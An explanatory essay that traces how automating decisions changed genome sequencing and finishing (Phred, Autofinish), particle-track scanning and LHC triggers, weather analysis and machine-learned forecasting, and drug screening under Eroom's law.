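The Human Genome Project allowed at most one error per 10,000 bases in finished sequence. Ewing and Green found that the best part of a single trace could often meet this standard, so nobody had to edit that part or confirm it by reading the opposite strand. Many laboratories had previously required such confirmation as a rule of thumb. The scores also made trimming unnecessary, because the assembly program could use the weak ends of reads while giving them less weight. The longer reads were especially helpful for human DNA because they could bridge more of its many repeated stretches.

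The same scores turned the decision about when to stop working on a sequence from a matter of judgement into largely a calculation. In *Consed*, Gordon, Abajian and Green (1998) recommended setting a target first, such as four errors in a piece of 40,000 bases. Software then adds up the error probabilities of all the bases, counting each missing base as one error. If every base scored Q40, the total would be four. If the total is too high, the laboratory collects more data or edits the sequence where the expected errors are concentrated, until the total falls below four.

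### Finishing and Autofinish

After a laboratory has sequenced thousands of random fragments and assembled them, the sequence usually has gaps and weak spots. Finishing means choosing extra reads to fix them. A finisher might repeat a read that failed, order a custom primer (a short piece of DNA that makes a read start at a chosen place), or use PCR, a reaction that copies DNA, to span a gap. The laboratory then makes these reads and reassembles the sequence, and the finisher checks it again. Each cycle is called a round.

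Gordon and colleagues called finishing a bottleneck in 1998. *Automated Finishing with Autofinish* (2001) reported that finishing was still falling behind bulk sequencing, partly because people made most of the decisions. The Autofinish program chooses the reads instead, using the quality scores that Phred made available.

Autofinish first uses the project's existing reads to estimate how good a new read is likely to be. It then picks the read expected to fix the most errors per dollar. For example, it would choose a $5 read expected to fix 0.5 errors over a $4 read expected to fix 0.3. After each choice, the program lowers the value of any overlapping reads, because the chosen read should already fix some of the same errors. It stops when no remaining read is expected to fix at least 0.02 errors. Autofinish considers reads with standard primers first, then custom primers, and suggests PCR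 only as a last resort.

The University of Washington used Autofinish for the first three rounds of 21 projects in 1998 and 1999, and a person finished whatever was left. Autofinish chose between 60% and 100% of the extra reads in each project, and five projects needed no human choices. The largest project was the six-million-base genome of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which had 1,637 finishing reads. According to the paper's text, people chose 342 of them, but its table lists 1,195 as chosen by Autofinish, which would leave 442. Either way, the program made roughly three-quarters of the choices.

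Later versions of Autofinish did better, choosing every read in 14 of 15 projects that the university started and completed in late 2000. But the results leave out seven other projects that began in the same months and were still unfinished, and those may well have been the hardest.

The developers also compared Autofinish directly with a human finisher, because its high share of the reads doesn't show that it chose good ones. A finisher with more than two years' experience finished five pieces of DNA, each about 130,000 to 190,000 bases long. She did each piece twice, once on her own and once after three rounds of Autofinish. After three rounds, the program and the finisher had closed the same number of gaps in two pieces. The program had closed one more gap than she had in a third piece and one fewer in each of the other two. Both methods failed to close two gaps in the piece with the least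 initial data.

The finisher took two to six times as long to choose reads on her own as she did with Autofinish. The two methods used about the same number and type of reads, so the program probably didn't raise laboratory costs. They also needed similar numbers of rounds. With Autofinish, closing all the gaps took two fewer rounds in one project and one more in another, where a single read failed in the laboratory. The finisher had chosen the same read in her version, and it worked.

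The finisher's own versions were more accurate than those that began with Autofinish. In the four completed projects, hers contained 21 detected errors, or 0.35 per 10,000 bases, while the Autofinish versions contained 46, or 0.76. Both rates were better than Autofinish's target of one error per 10,000 bases. *Automated Finishing with Autofinish* estimates that the software would have needed 12% more reads to match her accuracy. Both methods left about 70% more errors than the quality scores predicted, partly because copying the DNA for sequencing had introduced mistakes. Phred cannot detect these mistakes because the trace correctly shows a base that wasn't in the original DNA.

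The program's developers ran this small test with one finisher, but it still measures how much this step sped up more carefully than a before-and-after comparison would. The number of rounds hardly changed, and each round required laboratory work, so an individual piece of DNA probably wasn't finished much sooner. Autofinish mainly saved skilled labour. The University of Washington began sending new projects through it without assigning a finisher, and the university's genome centre reported a higher finishing rate, although the paper gives no figure.

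Some other laboratories rejected the program after a skilled finisher disagreed with a few of its suggestions. The comparison suggests this was a poor way to judge it. In one project, Autofinish and a finisher closed the gaps with almost entirely different sets of reads, and she missed four weak regions that the program found.

### Draft and finished sequence

Finishing fell far behind drafting in the Human Genome Project. *Automation for Genomics, Part One* (Meldrum, 2000) reports that draft human sequence grew from 146 million to 2,938 million bases between October 1998 and June 2000, a factor of 20. Finished sequence grew from 186 million to 645 million bases between February 1998 and June 2000, a factor of about 3.5. The project therefore added roughly 140 million bases of draft sequence a month and roughly 16 million bases of finished sequence.

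The bottleneck seems to have moved from bulk sequencing to finishing, but the project had also chosen to put drafts first. A draft could contain many gaps, and each stretch had to be read only about four times on average, counting bases that scored Q20 or better. Once the project turned to finishing, it finished about 2.2 billion more bases between June 2000 and May 2004, or nearly 50 million a month, three times the earlier rate. Better tools no doubt helped, but finishing must have been slow earlier partly because it wasn't the priority.

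Finishing still took about as much time and money as the draft, even though the draft already covered about 90% of the part of the genome that the project wanted to sequence. By 2004 the project had reduced the gaps from about 150,000 to 341. Most of the remaining gaps were in or near long duplicated stretches that the available methods could not sort out, so software that chose reads faster would not have closed them. Some other gaps remained because their DNA was hard to copy in bacteria, as the project's method required. The Scientist's *Minding the human genome gap* describes how researchers closed three of these with a newer sequencing technology.

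### Software, machines and money

Phred can't explain the whole increase in output, because several other things were changing when it arrived, most obviously the machines. According to a history of automated sequencing in The Scientist, a magazine for biologists, ABI's first instrument could read up to 6,400 bases a day. By about 2005 its latest model could read up to two million, roughly 300 times as many. Much of that gain came from replacing slab gels with capillaries, tubes no wider than a hair, which could process 96 samples side by side. The sequencing centres used earlier capillary models for the draft, so the improvement between 1998 and 2000 was smaller.

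Capillaries also removed some of the decisions. On a slab gel, software or a person had to determine where one sample's lane ended and the next began. Capillaries made this unnecessary by keeping each sample in its own tube. Other machines took over manual work. For example, robots could pick 3,500 bacterial colonies an hour for sequencing.

Competition and extra funding also help explain why draft sequence grew so rapidly and why the public project left finishing until later. Celera Genomics, a private company founded in 1998, set out to sequence the human genome before the public project did. In response, the public project brought forward its draft, and its funders paid for more sequencing. Celera and the public project announced their results on the same day in June 2000.

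Reading three billion bases four times over takes about 24 million reads of 500 bases. At a minute per trace, checking them by hand would have taken roughly 200 working years, whereas Phred could have read them all on one ordinary workstation in under five months. Two hundred working years is a lot of labour, but not an impossible amount for a project spread over some twenty centres. The saving in labour is therefore too small to explain most of a twentyfold increase in draft sequence.

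*Base Qualities Help Sequencing Software* gives software a larger role, arguing that laboratories could have run thousands of gels twenty years earlier but could not have assembled the results without suitable programs. The paper came from the Sanger Centre, which wrote sequencing software and so was not a neutral judge, but the argument is sound, if incomplete. More machines would have been of limited use if people had to examine their output, but Phred could not produce reads. By 1998, most groups sequencing the human genome were already using Phred and its companion programs, which leaves no good comparison group for separating the effect of the software from that of the machines.

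Automating decisions contributed much less to the later fall in sequencing costs. In 2005, sequencing three billion bases on the best capillary machines still cost well over $10 million, according to *Firms Take on the $100,000 Challenge* (2005), an article in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN. By the early 2020s, sequencing a human genome cost less than $1,000. This more than 10,000-fold drop came mainly from new chemistry and from machines that read millions of fragments at once. These machines needed automatic base-calling because nobody could check so many reads by eye, and *ParticleCall*, a paper on software for such machines, notes that their programs often report Phred scores. But base-calling was already automatic, so making it faster could not have cut the cost nearly that much.

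### What cheap sequencing changed in biology

Sequencing became much faster for individual biologists. In the early 1990s, a friend of Jonathan Eisen, then a graduate student, used an automated machine to sequence 10,000 bases for him in two weeks. Eisen told The Scientist that doing it by hand would have taken at least a year. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew from about 680,000 bases in 1982 to 44.5 billion in 2004. Biologists could now compare whole genomes to study evolution, or look up a gene instead of spending months isolating it.

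The slow work of finishing also improved the science. When researchers compared the 2004 catalogue of human genes with the earlier draft, they found at least one error in the draft version of 58% of the gene transcripts. The estimated number of human genes fell from about 30,000 to between 20,000 and 25,000, mainly because researchers had earlier counted fragments of the same gene as separate genes. A count of bases sequenced would not reflect this improvement.

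Medicine changed more slowly. Around 2005, The Scientist described genome sequencing as "just a bit player in the clinic at best", because it was expensive and nobody knew what most of the sequence meant. Cost is now largely solved, but working out what a genetic difference does still often takes experiments on cells or animals, or studies of many patients. The output of new drugs also did not rise in proportion to the fall in sequencing costs.

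Researchers published the genome of the coronavirus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, less than two weeks after China first reported a cluster of cases to the World Health Organization. Vaccine developers started work from the sequence within days, but testing and producing the first vaccines took most of the rest of the year.

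## Reading particle tracks and drawing weather maps

Particle physicists once employed large staffs to read photographs, much as sequencing laboratories employed people to check traces. Weather forecasters drew a new map of the atmosphere by hand several times a day. Computers took over more and more of this work from the 1950s on. The amount of data in both fields then grew far beyond what any staff could have looked at.

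### Scanning bubble-chamber film

A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid, often hydrogen, kept on the verge of boiling. A charged particle passing through leaves a trail of tiny bubbles, which cameras photograph from two or more angles. A magnetic field bends the track, and the amount of bending gives the particle's momentum. Neutral particles leave no trail, so someone has to infer them, for example from two tracks that form a V with no track leading to its point.

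Tautfest's *Instrumentation for High-Energy Research* (1966) describes a system in which human judgement controlled every step. A scanner viewed each photograph on a projection table and decided whether it contained a kind of event that the physicists had already chosen as interesting. If it did, the scanner sketched the event and noted its position. An operator at a measuring machine then recorded points along each track, to within a few thousandths of a millimetre on the film. A computer program used the points to reconstruct the tracks in three dimensions and tested which particles could have made them. A physicist then checked the output and accepted one explanation.

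People scanned images for particle tracks before the bubble chamber was invented. In the 1940s, physicists at Bristol recorded cosmic rays on photographic plates. Creţu's *Human Computers as Instruments* reports that a plate of four square centimetres held about 1,700 tracks and took 60 hours to scan. Most of the scanners were women without formal training in physics.

Bubble chambers produced pictures much faster. Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley started up a 72-inch chamber in 1959 that could take about a million photographs a year, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Alvarez. *The Analysis of Track Chamber Photographs Using Flying Spot Digitizers* (Powell, 1966) reports that by the end of 1965, three chambers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, were producing more than 300,000 a week. Looking at each picture once, for one minute, would have kept about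 125 people busy full time.

### Alvarez's better tools

In his Nobel lecture, *Recent Developments in Particle Physics* (Alvarez, 1969), Alvarez recalled that his 1955 plan for the large chamber already called for semi-automatic measuring machines and for computers to reconstruct the tracks. His group then built a series of machines that left the operator less and less to do. With one, the operator moved a small window along a track while the computer picked out the points that belonged to that track. With a later one, the Spiral Reader, the operator only had to centre the picture on the point where the tracks met. The machine scanned the picture in a spiral, and a program discarded tracks that didn't come from that point.

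Software also took over work that physicists had done themselves. Collisions conserve energy and momentum, but the measured values never balance exactly. A physicist would plot the track directions on a chart and adjust the angles and momenta, within their likely errors, until everything balanced. Even an experienced physicist could solve only a few of these problems a day. In the late 1950s several members of the group stopped to write a program to do this, while unanalysed results piled up. A visitor called this a "foolish deployment of our forces" and said that the same people, working by hand, could settle some important physics in a month or two. Alvarez replied that the program would produce a lot more physics over the next few years. By early 1969 the group was measuring 1.5 million events a year, with only a modest increase in staff. Physicists still had to choose between explanations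 when an event fitted more than one.

Another program printed hundreds of graphs at a time, so physicists no longer had to decide which ones were worth plotting. More graphs meant more chance bumps that looked like new particles. At Alvarez's suggestion, a colleague wrote a program that generated a hundred fake graphs from a smooth curve, and physicists looked through them with the real one hidden in the pile. The first experimenter to try this had been confident about his bump, but he passed over his own graph and picked two of the fakes.

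The group left the search of the film to people. Galison (1999) explains in *Author's Response* that Alvarez wanted a mixture of people and machines at every level of the laboratory, partly to get more pictures scanned per hour of labour. But Alvarez also believed that machines would remain worse than people at recognising the unexpected, and that the important physics lay in completely unknown particles, not in slightly better measurements of known ones. In 1956, for example, people looking at his group's film noticed a pattern that nobody had written down as something to look for. Muons, heavy relatives of the electron, seemed to stop, leave a short gap and start again. They had made two hydrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released had thrown them out.

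### The Hough-Powell Device

Paul Hough and Brian Powell began work at CERN in 1959 on a machine meant to reduce human intervention as far as possible. The Hough-Powell Device swept a tiny spot of light across each photograph about 1,500 times and sent the computer the position of everything dark it crossed. A program then searched those positions for expected patterns.

This worked well on simple pictures from spark chambers, detectors in which a particle leaves a row of sparks. In one experiment the device selected and measured 1,200 pictures an hour, and a sister machine reached 1,800. On several thousand spark-chamber pictures, the machine and a person agreed about 92% of the time on which to keep. Powell considered most of the disagreements legitimate, such as those over sparks too faint for the machine to detect reliably.

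Bubble-chamber pictures contained too many unrelated tracks for this. A person still had to search the film and mark three rough points on each interesting track to show the program where to look. The device then measured 70 events an hour. The laboratory compared 691 events measured both by the device and by hand, and found that the two measurements led to different interpretations for 23 of them. Powell blamed the device for 11 of these and the hand measurements for 7, and could not resolve the other 5. The device was therefore nearly as reliable as people at measuring events, but people still chose which events to measure.

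Powell treated human help as a way around the limits of current programs, while Alvarez considered it a lasting advantage. Both saw the same weakness in the programs, which searched a particular region for a particular shape. Powell wrote that "if something unexpected occurs, the computer is no help." In *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, Galison (1992) argues that physicists saw each way of handling the flood of pictures as a claim about what it meant to be a physicist.

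Berkeley kept an operator in the process, and its two Spiral Readers still measured 1.25 million events in a year, which is about 70 an hour each even if they ran nonstop. The CERN figure is about three years older and comes from the device's first bubble-chamber experiment, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that full automation had no large speed advantage at the time.

Discoveries came quickly once the new equipment was running. Alvarez's group found the first of a series of very short-lived particles in 1960. But automated analysis arrived together with the liquid-filled chambers. Because liquid is much denser than gas, Alvarez had expected collisions to be 100 times as frequent as in older cloud chambers. One cloud chamber had photographed only a few examples of a key reaction in two years. New accelerators supplied the particles. Without the measuring machines and programs,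 most of the film would probably have gone unmeasured, but better analysis alone could not have produced many discoveries from a few events a year.

Physicists never fully automated the search of bubble-chamber film, because they stopped using film first. According to CERN Courier, bubble chambers remained important until the mid-1980s, when electronic detectors replaced them. These detectors sent their signals straight to a computer, which could select events while the experiment was running.

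### How a collider decides what to keep

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), bunches of protons cross inside each of the main detectors up to 40 million times a second. The data from one crossing make up an event. The fastest of CERN's 1965 machines read 1,800 pictures an hour, so it would have needed two and a half years to read one second's worth of events. The experiments can't store all these events, so an automatic system called a trigger selects which to keep.

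CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose experiments, does this in two stages:

| Stage | Events in per second | Events out per second | Time for each event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 trigger | 40 million | up to 100,000 | 3.8 microseconds |
| High-level trigger | up to 100,000 | about 1,000 in 2015–2018, several thousand more recently | a few tenths of a second |

The Level-1 trigger consists of custom electronics. While the detector holds the full data in a short-term memory, the trigger receives a coarse summary, such as the energy in each region and any likely muons. It checks this summary against several hundred conditions, such as a muon above a certain momentum. If the event meets none of them, newer data overwrites it and the event is lost. According to the rates in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*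 (2025), this stage rejects 399 of every 400 events.

The high-level trigger runs on a large group of computers. It has time to read the full data for each surviving event, reconstruct the particles more accurately and apply stricter conditions. Physicists spend months or years analysing the events that pass.

Nobody could make these choices one at a time, so physicists decide on the rules. They have to set the thresholds high enough to keep the data rate down, so a new particle with little energy may never pass them. When a scanner missed something on film, the photograph stayed in the archive, where someone else could find it years later. But an event that the trigger rejects can never be recovered, as *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) points out, so any mistake in the menu limits every later analysis.

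### Looking for events nobody expected

Physicists protect against this in several ways. They store a small random sample of events regardless of content, and a fixed fraction of those that meet looser conditions. For some types of event they save only a short summary, so they can keep many more. They also store some data unprocessed until computers are free.

More recently, CMS has added two triggers that use neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, to look for unusual events instead of a particular kind of particle. One, CICADA, receives the energy deposits as an 18-by-14-pixel image. The other, AXOL1TL, receives measurements of up to 19 objects, such as muons and jets (sprays of particles). According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), CICADA takes roughly 100 nanoseconds per event and AXOL1TL about 50, well within the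 time limit.

Both methods build on the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. CMS trains its networks on randomly chosen events, almost all of which are ordinary, so they learn to rebuild ordinary events well and unusual ones badly. The version of AXOL1TL introduced in 2025 scores an event by adding up the squared differences between each input xᵢ and its rebuilt value xᵢ′:

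score = Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Suppose an event has three inputs, with values 5, 2 and 1. If the network rebuilds them as 4, 2 and 1, the score is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If it rebuilds them as 2, 2 and 3, the score is 9 + 0 + 4 = 13. The trigger keeps events whose score is above a threshold, which physicists set according to how many events they can store.

The early evidence is encouraging but limited. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* reports that known particles, including the Z boson, stand out among the events AXOL1TL selects, so AXOL1TL isn't just collecting detector noise. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) says an initial analysis found that CICADA keeps events that the standard Level-1 triggers miss. ATLAS, the other general-purpose experiment, deployed its first anomaly-detection trigger for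 the 2026 run. Physicists are still searching the data, and none of these triggers has yet led to a new particle.

An anomaly trigger can also miss new particles. A particle that looks ordinary in 19 coarse measurements will get a low score, however strange it would look in the full data. These triggers depend less on what physicists expected, but someone still chose the inputs and the threshold.

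### Drawing the weather map by hand

Before computers, forecasters started with a map. Stations reported pressure, wind and temperature at the same hour, and an analyst drew isobars, lines joining places with equal pressure. Where stations were far apart, as over the oceans, the analyst inferred the lines from the previous map, the winds and experience. Analysts could also ignore a report that looked wrong. Two competent analysts would therefore draw somewhat different maps from the same reports.

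A calculated forecast depends heavily on this starting picture. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a trial forecast calculated by hand from the equations of physics. It predicted that the pressure at one place would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal sea-level pressure, but the real pressure barely changed. The meteorologist Peter Lynch later showed that the main cause of the error was a mismatch between the winds and pressures in the starting data, and that smoothing the data gave a reasonable forecast.

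Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann made the first computer forecasts in 1950, on the ENIAC computer. The forecasts still relied on hand-drawn maps, from which someone had to read a value for each of 270 grid points. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the time this manual work took hardly mattered. Once computers became fast enough for daily forecasts, the hand-drawn maps became an obvious bottleneck.

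### Objective analysis

Meteorologists called the replacement "objective analysis", because the same reports always give the same map. Early programs fitted smooth surfaces to the reports, which worked badly where stations were few. In Sweden in 1955, Páll Bergthórsson and Bo Döös started from a first guess and corrected it with the observations. George Cressman, who ran the US government's computer forecasting unit, published a simple and widely used version in 1959. It works as follows:

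1. Start with a guess for every grid point, usually an earlier forecast for the same hour.
2. At each station, subtract the guess from the observation. If the difference is implausibly large, discard the report.
3. Correct each grid point using the differences at all stations within a distance R, giving nearer stations more weight.
4. Repeat with a smaller R to add finer detail.

A station at distance r from the grid point gets the weight

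w = (R² − r²) / (R² + r²)

which is 1 at the grid point itself and falls to 0 at distance R. Suppose R is 600 km. Station A is 200 km away and reports a pressure 3 hPa above the guess, while station B is 450 km away and reports 2 hPa below it. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.28. In the usual form of the method, the correction is the weighted average:

(0.8 × 3 + 0.28 × (−2)) / (0.8 + 0.28) ≈ 1.7 hPa

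If the guess at the grid point was 1,008 hPa, the new value is 1,009.7. A plain average of the two stations would have added only 0.5. On the next pass, with R at 300 km, station B is too far away to affect the value.

The program thus decided how to fill the gaps and which reports to distrust, which had been the analyst's two main judgements. As a trigger designer would recognise, the check in step 2 may be unable to distinguish a correct report of a storm that the earlier forecast missed from a reading by a faulty instrument.

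### Seventy years of forecast scores

The US unit began regular computer forecasts in 1955, and at first they were no better than forecasts made by hand. By about 1958 its computer forecasts of winds and pressures high in the atmosphere were better than those made by hand. In those three years the unit had introduced automatic analysis, improved its model of the atmosphere and installed a faster computer, so the early record can't show how much each change contributed.

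Forecasts have improved steadily since. In *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015), Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet put the gain at about one day per decade for forecasts three to ten days ahead, which means a five-day forecast is about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier.

Forecasts have gained only a day per decade, even though computers became millions of times faster, because small errors in the starting map grow quickly. If these errors double every two days or so, each halving of the initial errors adds only about two days of useful forecast, so forecasters have needed exponential improvements in their tools to make steady progress.

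Researchers can partly separate the causes of better forecasts through reanalysis, in which weather centres rerun old observations through a single fixed system. Because the system doesn't change, any improvement in its forecasts over the years must come from better observations. Since about 1980, Northern Hemisphere forecasts from the fixed systems of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) have improved much less than the centre's daily forecasts. Most of the gain in the daily forecasts for that hemisphere therefore came from better models and analysis methods, and from the faster computers needed to run them.

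Satellites mattered more in the Southern Hemisphere, where oceans leave large gaps between stations. Forecasts there were much worse than in the north until the late 1990s, although weather satellites had been measuring the atmosphere for two decades. The gap then closed rapidly. Bauer and colleagues credit new analysis methods that could use the radiation measured by satellites directly, instead of first converting it to temperatures. Better satellite instruments arrived at about the same time and may explain part of the improvement, but satellites had already produced years of data that the older methods could not use well.

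Cressman's program replaced an analyst who could have done the same job more slowly. Modern analysis uses tens of millions of observations a day, many of them measurements of radiation that nobody could draw on a map, so no number of analysts could do it. Most of automated analysis's long-term contribution probably comes from this work that people could not do. That contribution is hard to separate from the effect of faster computers, because the new methods run the forecast model repeatedly to find the starting state that best fits the observations.

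### What human forecasters still add

Forecasters kept the job of correcting the computer's output, and weather services can measure how much their corrections help. In 2014 David Novak and colleagues published roughly two decades of results from the US Weather Prediction Center. For heavy rain a day ahead, its forecasters improved on the main American models by 20% to 40%, but on the more accurate European model by only 5% to 15%. They did not beat the best statistical combination of many model runs, which was corrected for known biases.

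The accuracy that forecasters added thus depended on which computer guidance they were correcting, and it shrank as the guidance improved. They still helped in some cases, especially when they changed the predicted temperature by a lot, and somebody has to explain a forecast to the people who must close a road or evacuate a town.

### Forecasts from machine learning

Machine-learning models forecast the weather from past examples instead of solving the equations of physics. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of ECMWF reanalysis. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts it six hours ahead, and repeats this to reach ten days. It beat ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. A year later DeepMind's GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts to show uncertainty, beat ECMWF's equivalent system on 97%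 of 1,320 measures.

Weather services adopted such models quickly. ECMWF began running its own alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and the US National Weather Service followed in December. The US agency said its new model needed 0.3% of the computing of the old one. In early results, a version that produces many possible forecasts stayed useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead, about as much as the field had usually gained in ten years. The new US model predicted hurricane tracks better than the old one but was worse at predicting hurricane strength.

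GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute, while the conventional model takes about an hour on a supercomputer. The total time to deliver a forecast falls much less, because a weather centre first spends several hours waiting for observations and analysing them. If the whole process takes six hours and the model accounts for one of them, an instant model would cut it to five. Forecasters gain more by using the spare computing power to run many more forecasts.

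Most of these models also depend on the older automation. They were trained on decades of machine-made analyses, and they start each forecast from a new one. Aardvark Weather, which a Cambridge-led team published in 2025, makes forecasts directly from observations, but it was also trained on reanalysis.

Machine-learned weather models can be less accurate when the weather is unlike the past weather they were trained on. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model still predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several leading machine-learned models, which tended to underestimate how far a record would be broken.

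### Decisions that can and can't be checked

Zhang and colleagues could measure this failure because the records had already been broken and the temperatures were known. Weather centres can run a new method beside the old one for months and compare both with the actual weather. Daily scores helped ECMWF put a machine-learned model into service less than two years after GraphCast appeared. Forecasters also learn from these scores when to distrust the model. A bad forecast can do serious harm, but forecasters can see the mistake in the next day's observations and correct the map with a new analysis.

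Trigger designers have no such test for particles that nobody has seen. They can check that a trigger keeps known particles, and they can simulate new ones. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026) compares the latest AXOL1TL with a conventional trigger using a range of simulated benchmark signals, each of which somebody had to imagine first.

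The random sample is far too small to solve the problem. Suppose the LHC produced a new particle once a day and the trigger always rejected it. If CMS stored 100 random events a second out of 40 million, it would record one of these particles about every 1,100 years.

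## Screening drug candidates by machine

Drug companies have to pick a few candidates out of an enormous number. From the 1980s on, they automated much of that choice, and a chemist could soon make hundreds of times as many compounds as before. Yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending kept falling, which makes drug discovery the main counterexample to the idea that automating decisions speeds up a field.

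### How chemists and pharmacologists worked

Before the 1980s, a medicinal chemist usually started with a substance that had a useful effect, such as a hormone or an older drug, and changed its structure a little at a time. Making one compound by hand could take days or weeks, so the chemist had to judge which variations were worth making. A pharmacologist then tested the compound on an animal or a piece of living tissue, and together they decided what to make next.

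In the 1960s, the British pharmacologist James Black worked on beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, by testing compounds on beating guinea pig heart tissue. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, describes Black's methods in Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. When Black's team later looked for drugs to reduce stomach acid, they tested some compounds in live animals. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but one experiment could show how much acid the stomach made, how the body handled the compound and what side effects it had.

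In the 1950s, doctors gave new compounds to patients much sooner than they would now. This was often careless and sometimes cruel, but it was a very good test of whether a drug worked in people.

### Making and testing compounds in bulk

Combinatorial chemistry replaced much of the chemist's choice of what to make. Chemists join every member of one set of building blocks to every member of the next, so three sets of 20 blocks, 60 in all, give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 compounds. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that combinatorial chemistry raised the number of drug-like compounds one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s.

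High-throughput screening automates the testing of drug candidates. A robot puts a tiny amount of each compound into its own well on a plastic plate, along with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe plays a part in the disease. The contents glow or change colour depending on whether the compound affects the target. A detector measures the signal, and software lists every compound whose signal is above a threshold as a "hit". Scannell and Bosley report that the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

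People still chose the target, set the threshold and decided which hits to develop. But the test itself had changed, as well as its speed. Testing a compound in a well on a plate can show that it binds to a protein, but not whether it reaches the right organ, damages the liver or helps a sick person. Scannell told Lubroth that in the early years, companies first made their compounds bind as strongly as possible, then found them so poor in other respects that they couldn't be fixed.

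Machine screening produced drugs, but far fewer than the industry had hoped. Sorafenib, a cancer drug that US regulators approved in 2005, came from a screen of about 200,000 compounds followed by combinatorial chemistry.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of industry research and development, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. At that rate, the same spending yielded about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950.

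Drug approvals held at roughly 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending rose, according to Scannell in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Comparing approvals with spending treats every approval as equal, but US law has required proof that a drug works only since 1962, so some of the extra money bought better evidence.

Scannell and colleagues gave four main explanations, and only one of them concerns screening:

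- **Competition from old drugs.** A new drug has to improve on the existing ones, most of which become cheap once their patents expire. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since new songs would sell badly if everyone could have the Beatles' catalogue for almost nothing. Generic drugs now fill more than 90% of US prescriptions, and companies have moved to diseases that are harder to treat.
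- **Tougher regulation.** Each drug scandal tends to add safety requirements, which regulators rarely remove. Scannell now thinks that blaming the regulator was too narrow, because the rules reflect what the public expects.
- **Overspending.** Drug research was so profitable for so long that companies often responded to problems by adding people and money.
- **Too much faith in brute force.** Companies overestimated how far molecular biology and mass screening would raise the odds that a compound is safe and effective in people.

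Automation is also not mainly to blame for the decline in productivity, which began about three decades before mass screening arrived. But the decline continued until 2010, whereas a technology that made finding drugs much more efficient should have slowed it.

Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, note that the 2012 paper's data ended in 2010, just when the trend seems to have turned. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, but spending has grown too, and Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per dollar have "bumped around flat". Genetics probably explains much of the change. Cheaper DNA sequencing helped researchers find groups of patients whose disease has a single genetic cause, which makes it easier to build a realistic laboratory test. However, a count of drugs overstates the recovery, because many of these diseases are rare and the average new drug, Scannell notes, now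 has fewer eligible patients.

### Predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley offer an explanation of how screening could improve greatly without helping much. Every test before the final clinical trial is a proxy for what a drug does in patients. A proxy's predictive validity is how well its ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the result people want. Scannell and Bosley measure it with the correlation coefficient ρ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a test no better than chance.

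Suppose a company screens N compounds and develops the one with the highest score. Let Y be a compound's score and R its true quality in patients, both measured in standard deviations from the average and both following the bell-shaped normal distribution. Then

R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

where ε is everything the test doesn't detect, which averages zero. A compound with score Y therefore has an expected quality of ρY, and the expected quality of the top pick is ρ times the expected highest score among N compounds. That highest score is about 3.24 for 1,000 compounds and 3.85 for 10,000. It grows slowly because very high scores are so rare. The table gives the expected quality of the top pick:

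| Predictive validity | 1,000 compounds | 10,000 compounds | 100,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |

With ρ at 0.4, screening ten times as many compounds raises the top pick from 1.30 to 1.54. Raising ρ to 0.5 without screening more compounds raises it to 1.62. To match that with the weaker test, the company would have to screen about 23,000 compounds. When ρ is only 0.1, even screening a hundred times as many compounds barely improves the top pick.

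Scannell and Bosley's own model uses a slightly different measure, the share of compounds passing a test that would go on to succeed. Over much of the range they examined, adding 0.1 to the correlation again raised this share more than testing ten times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as small or impossible to detect.

Using several weak tests is usually worse than using one good one. In one calculation, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients has to screen 14 candidates to find each good one. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, have to screen 70, and a larger share of the candidates they pass are bad. Adding a second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first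 but only weakly with results in patients.

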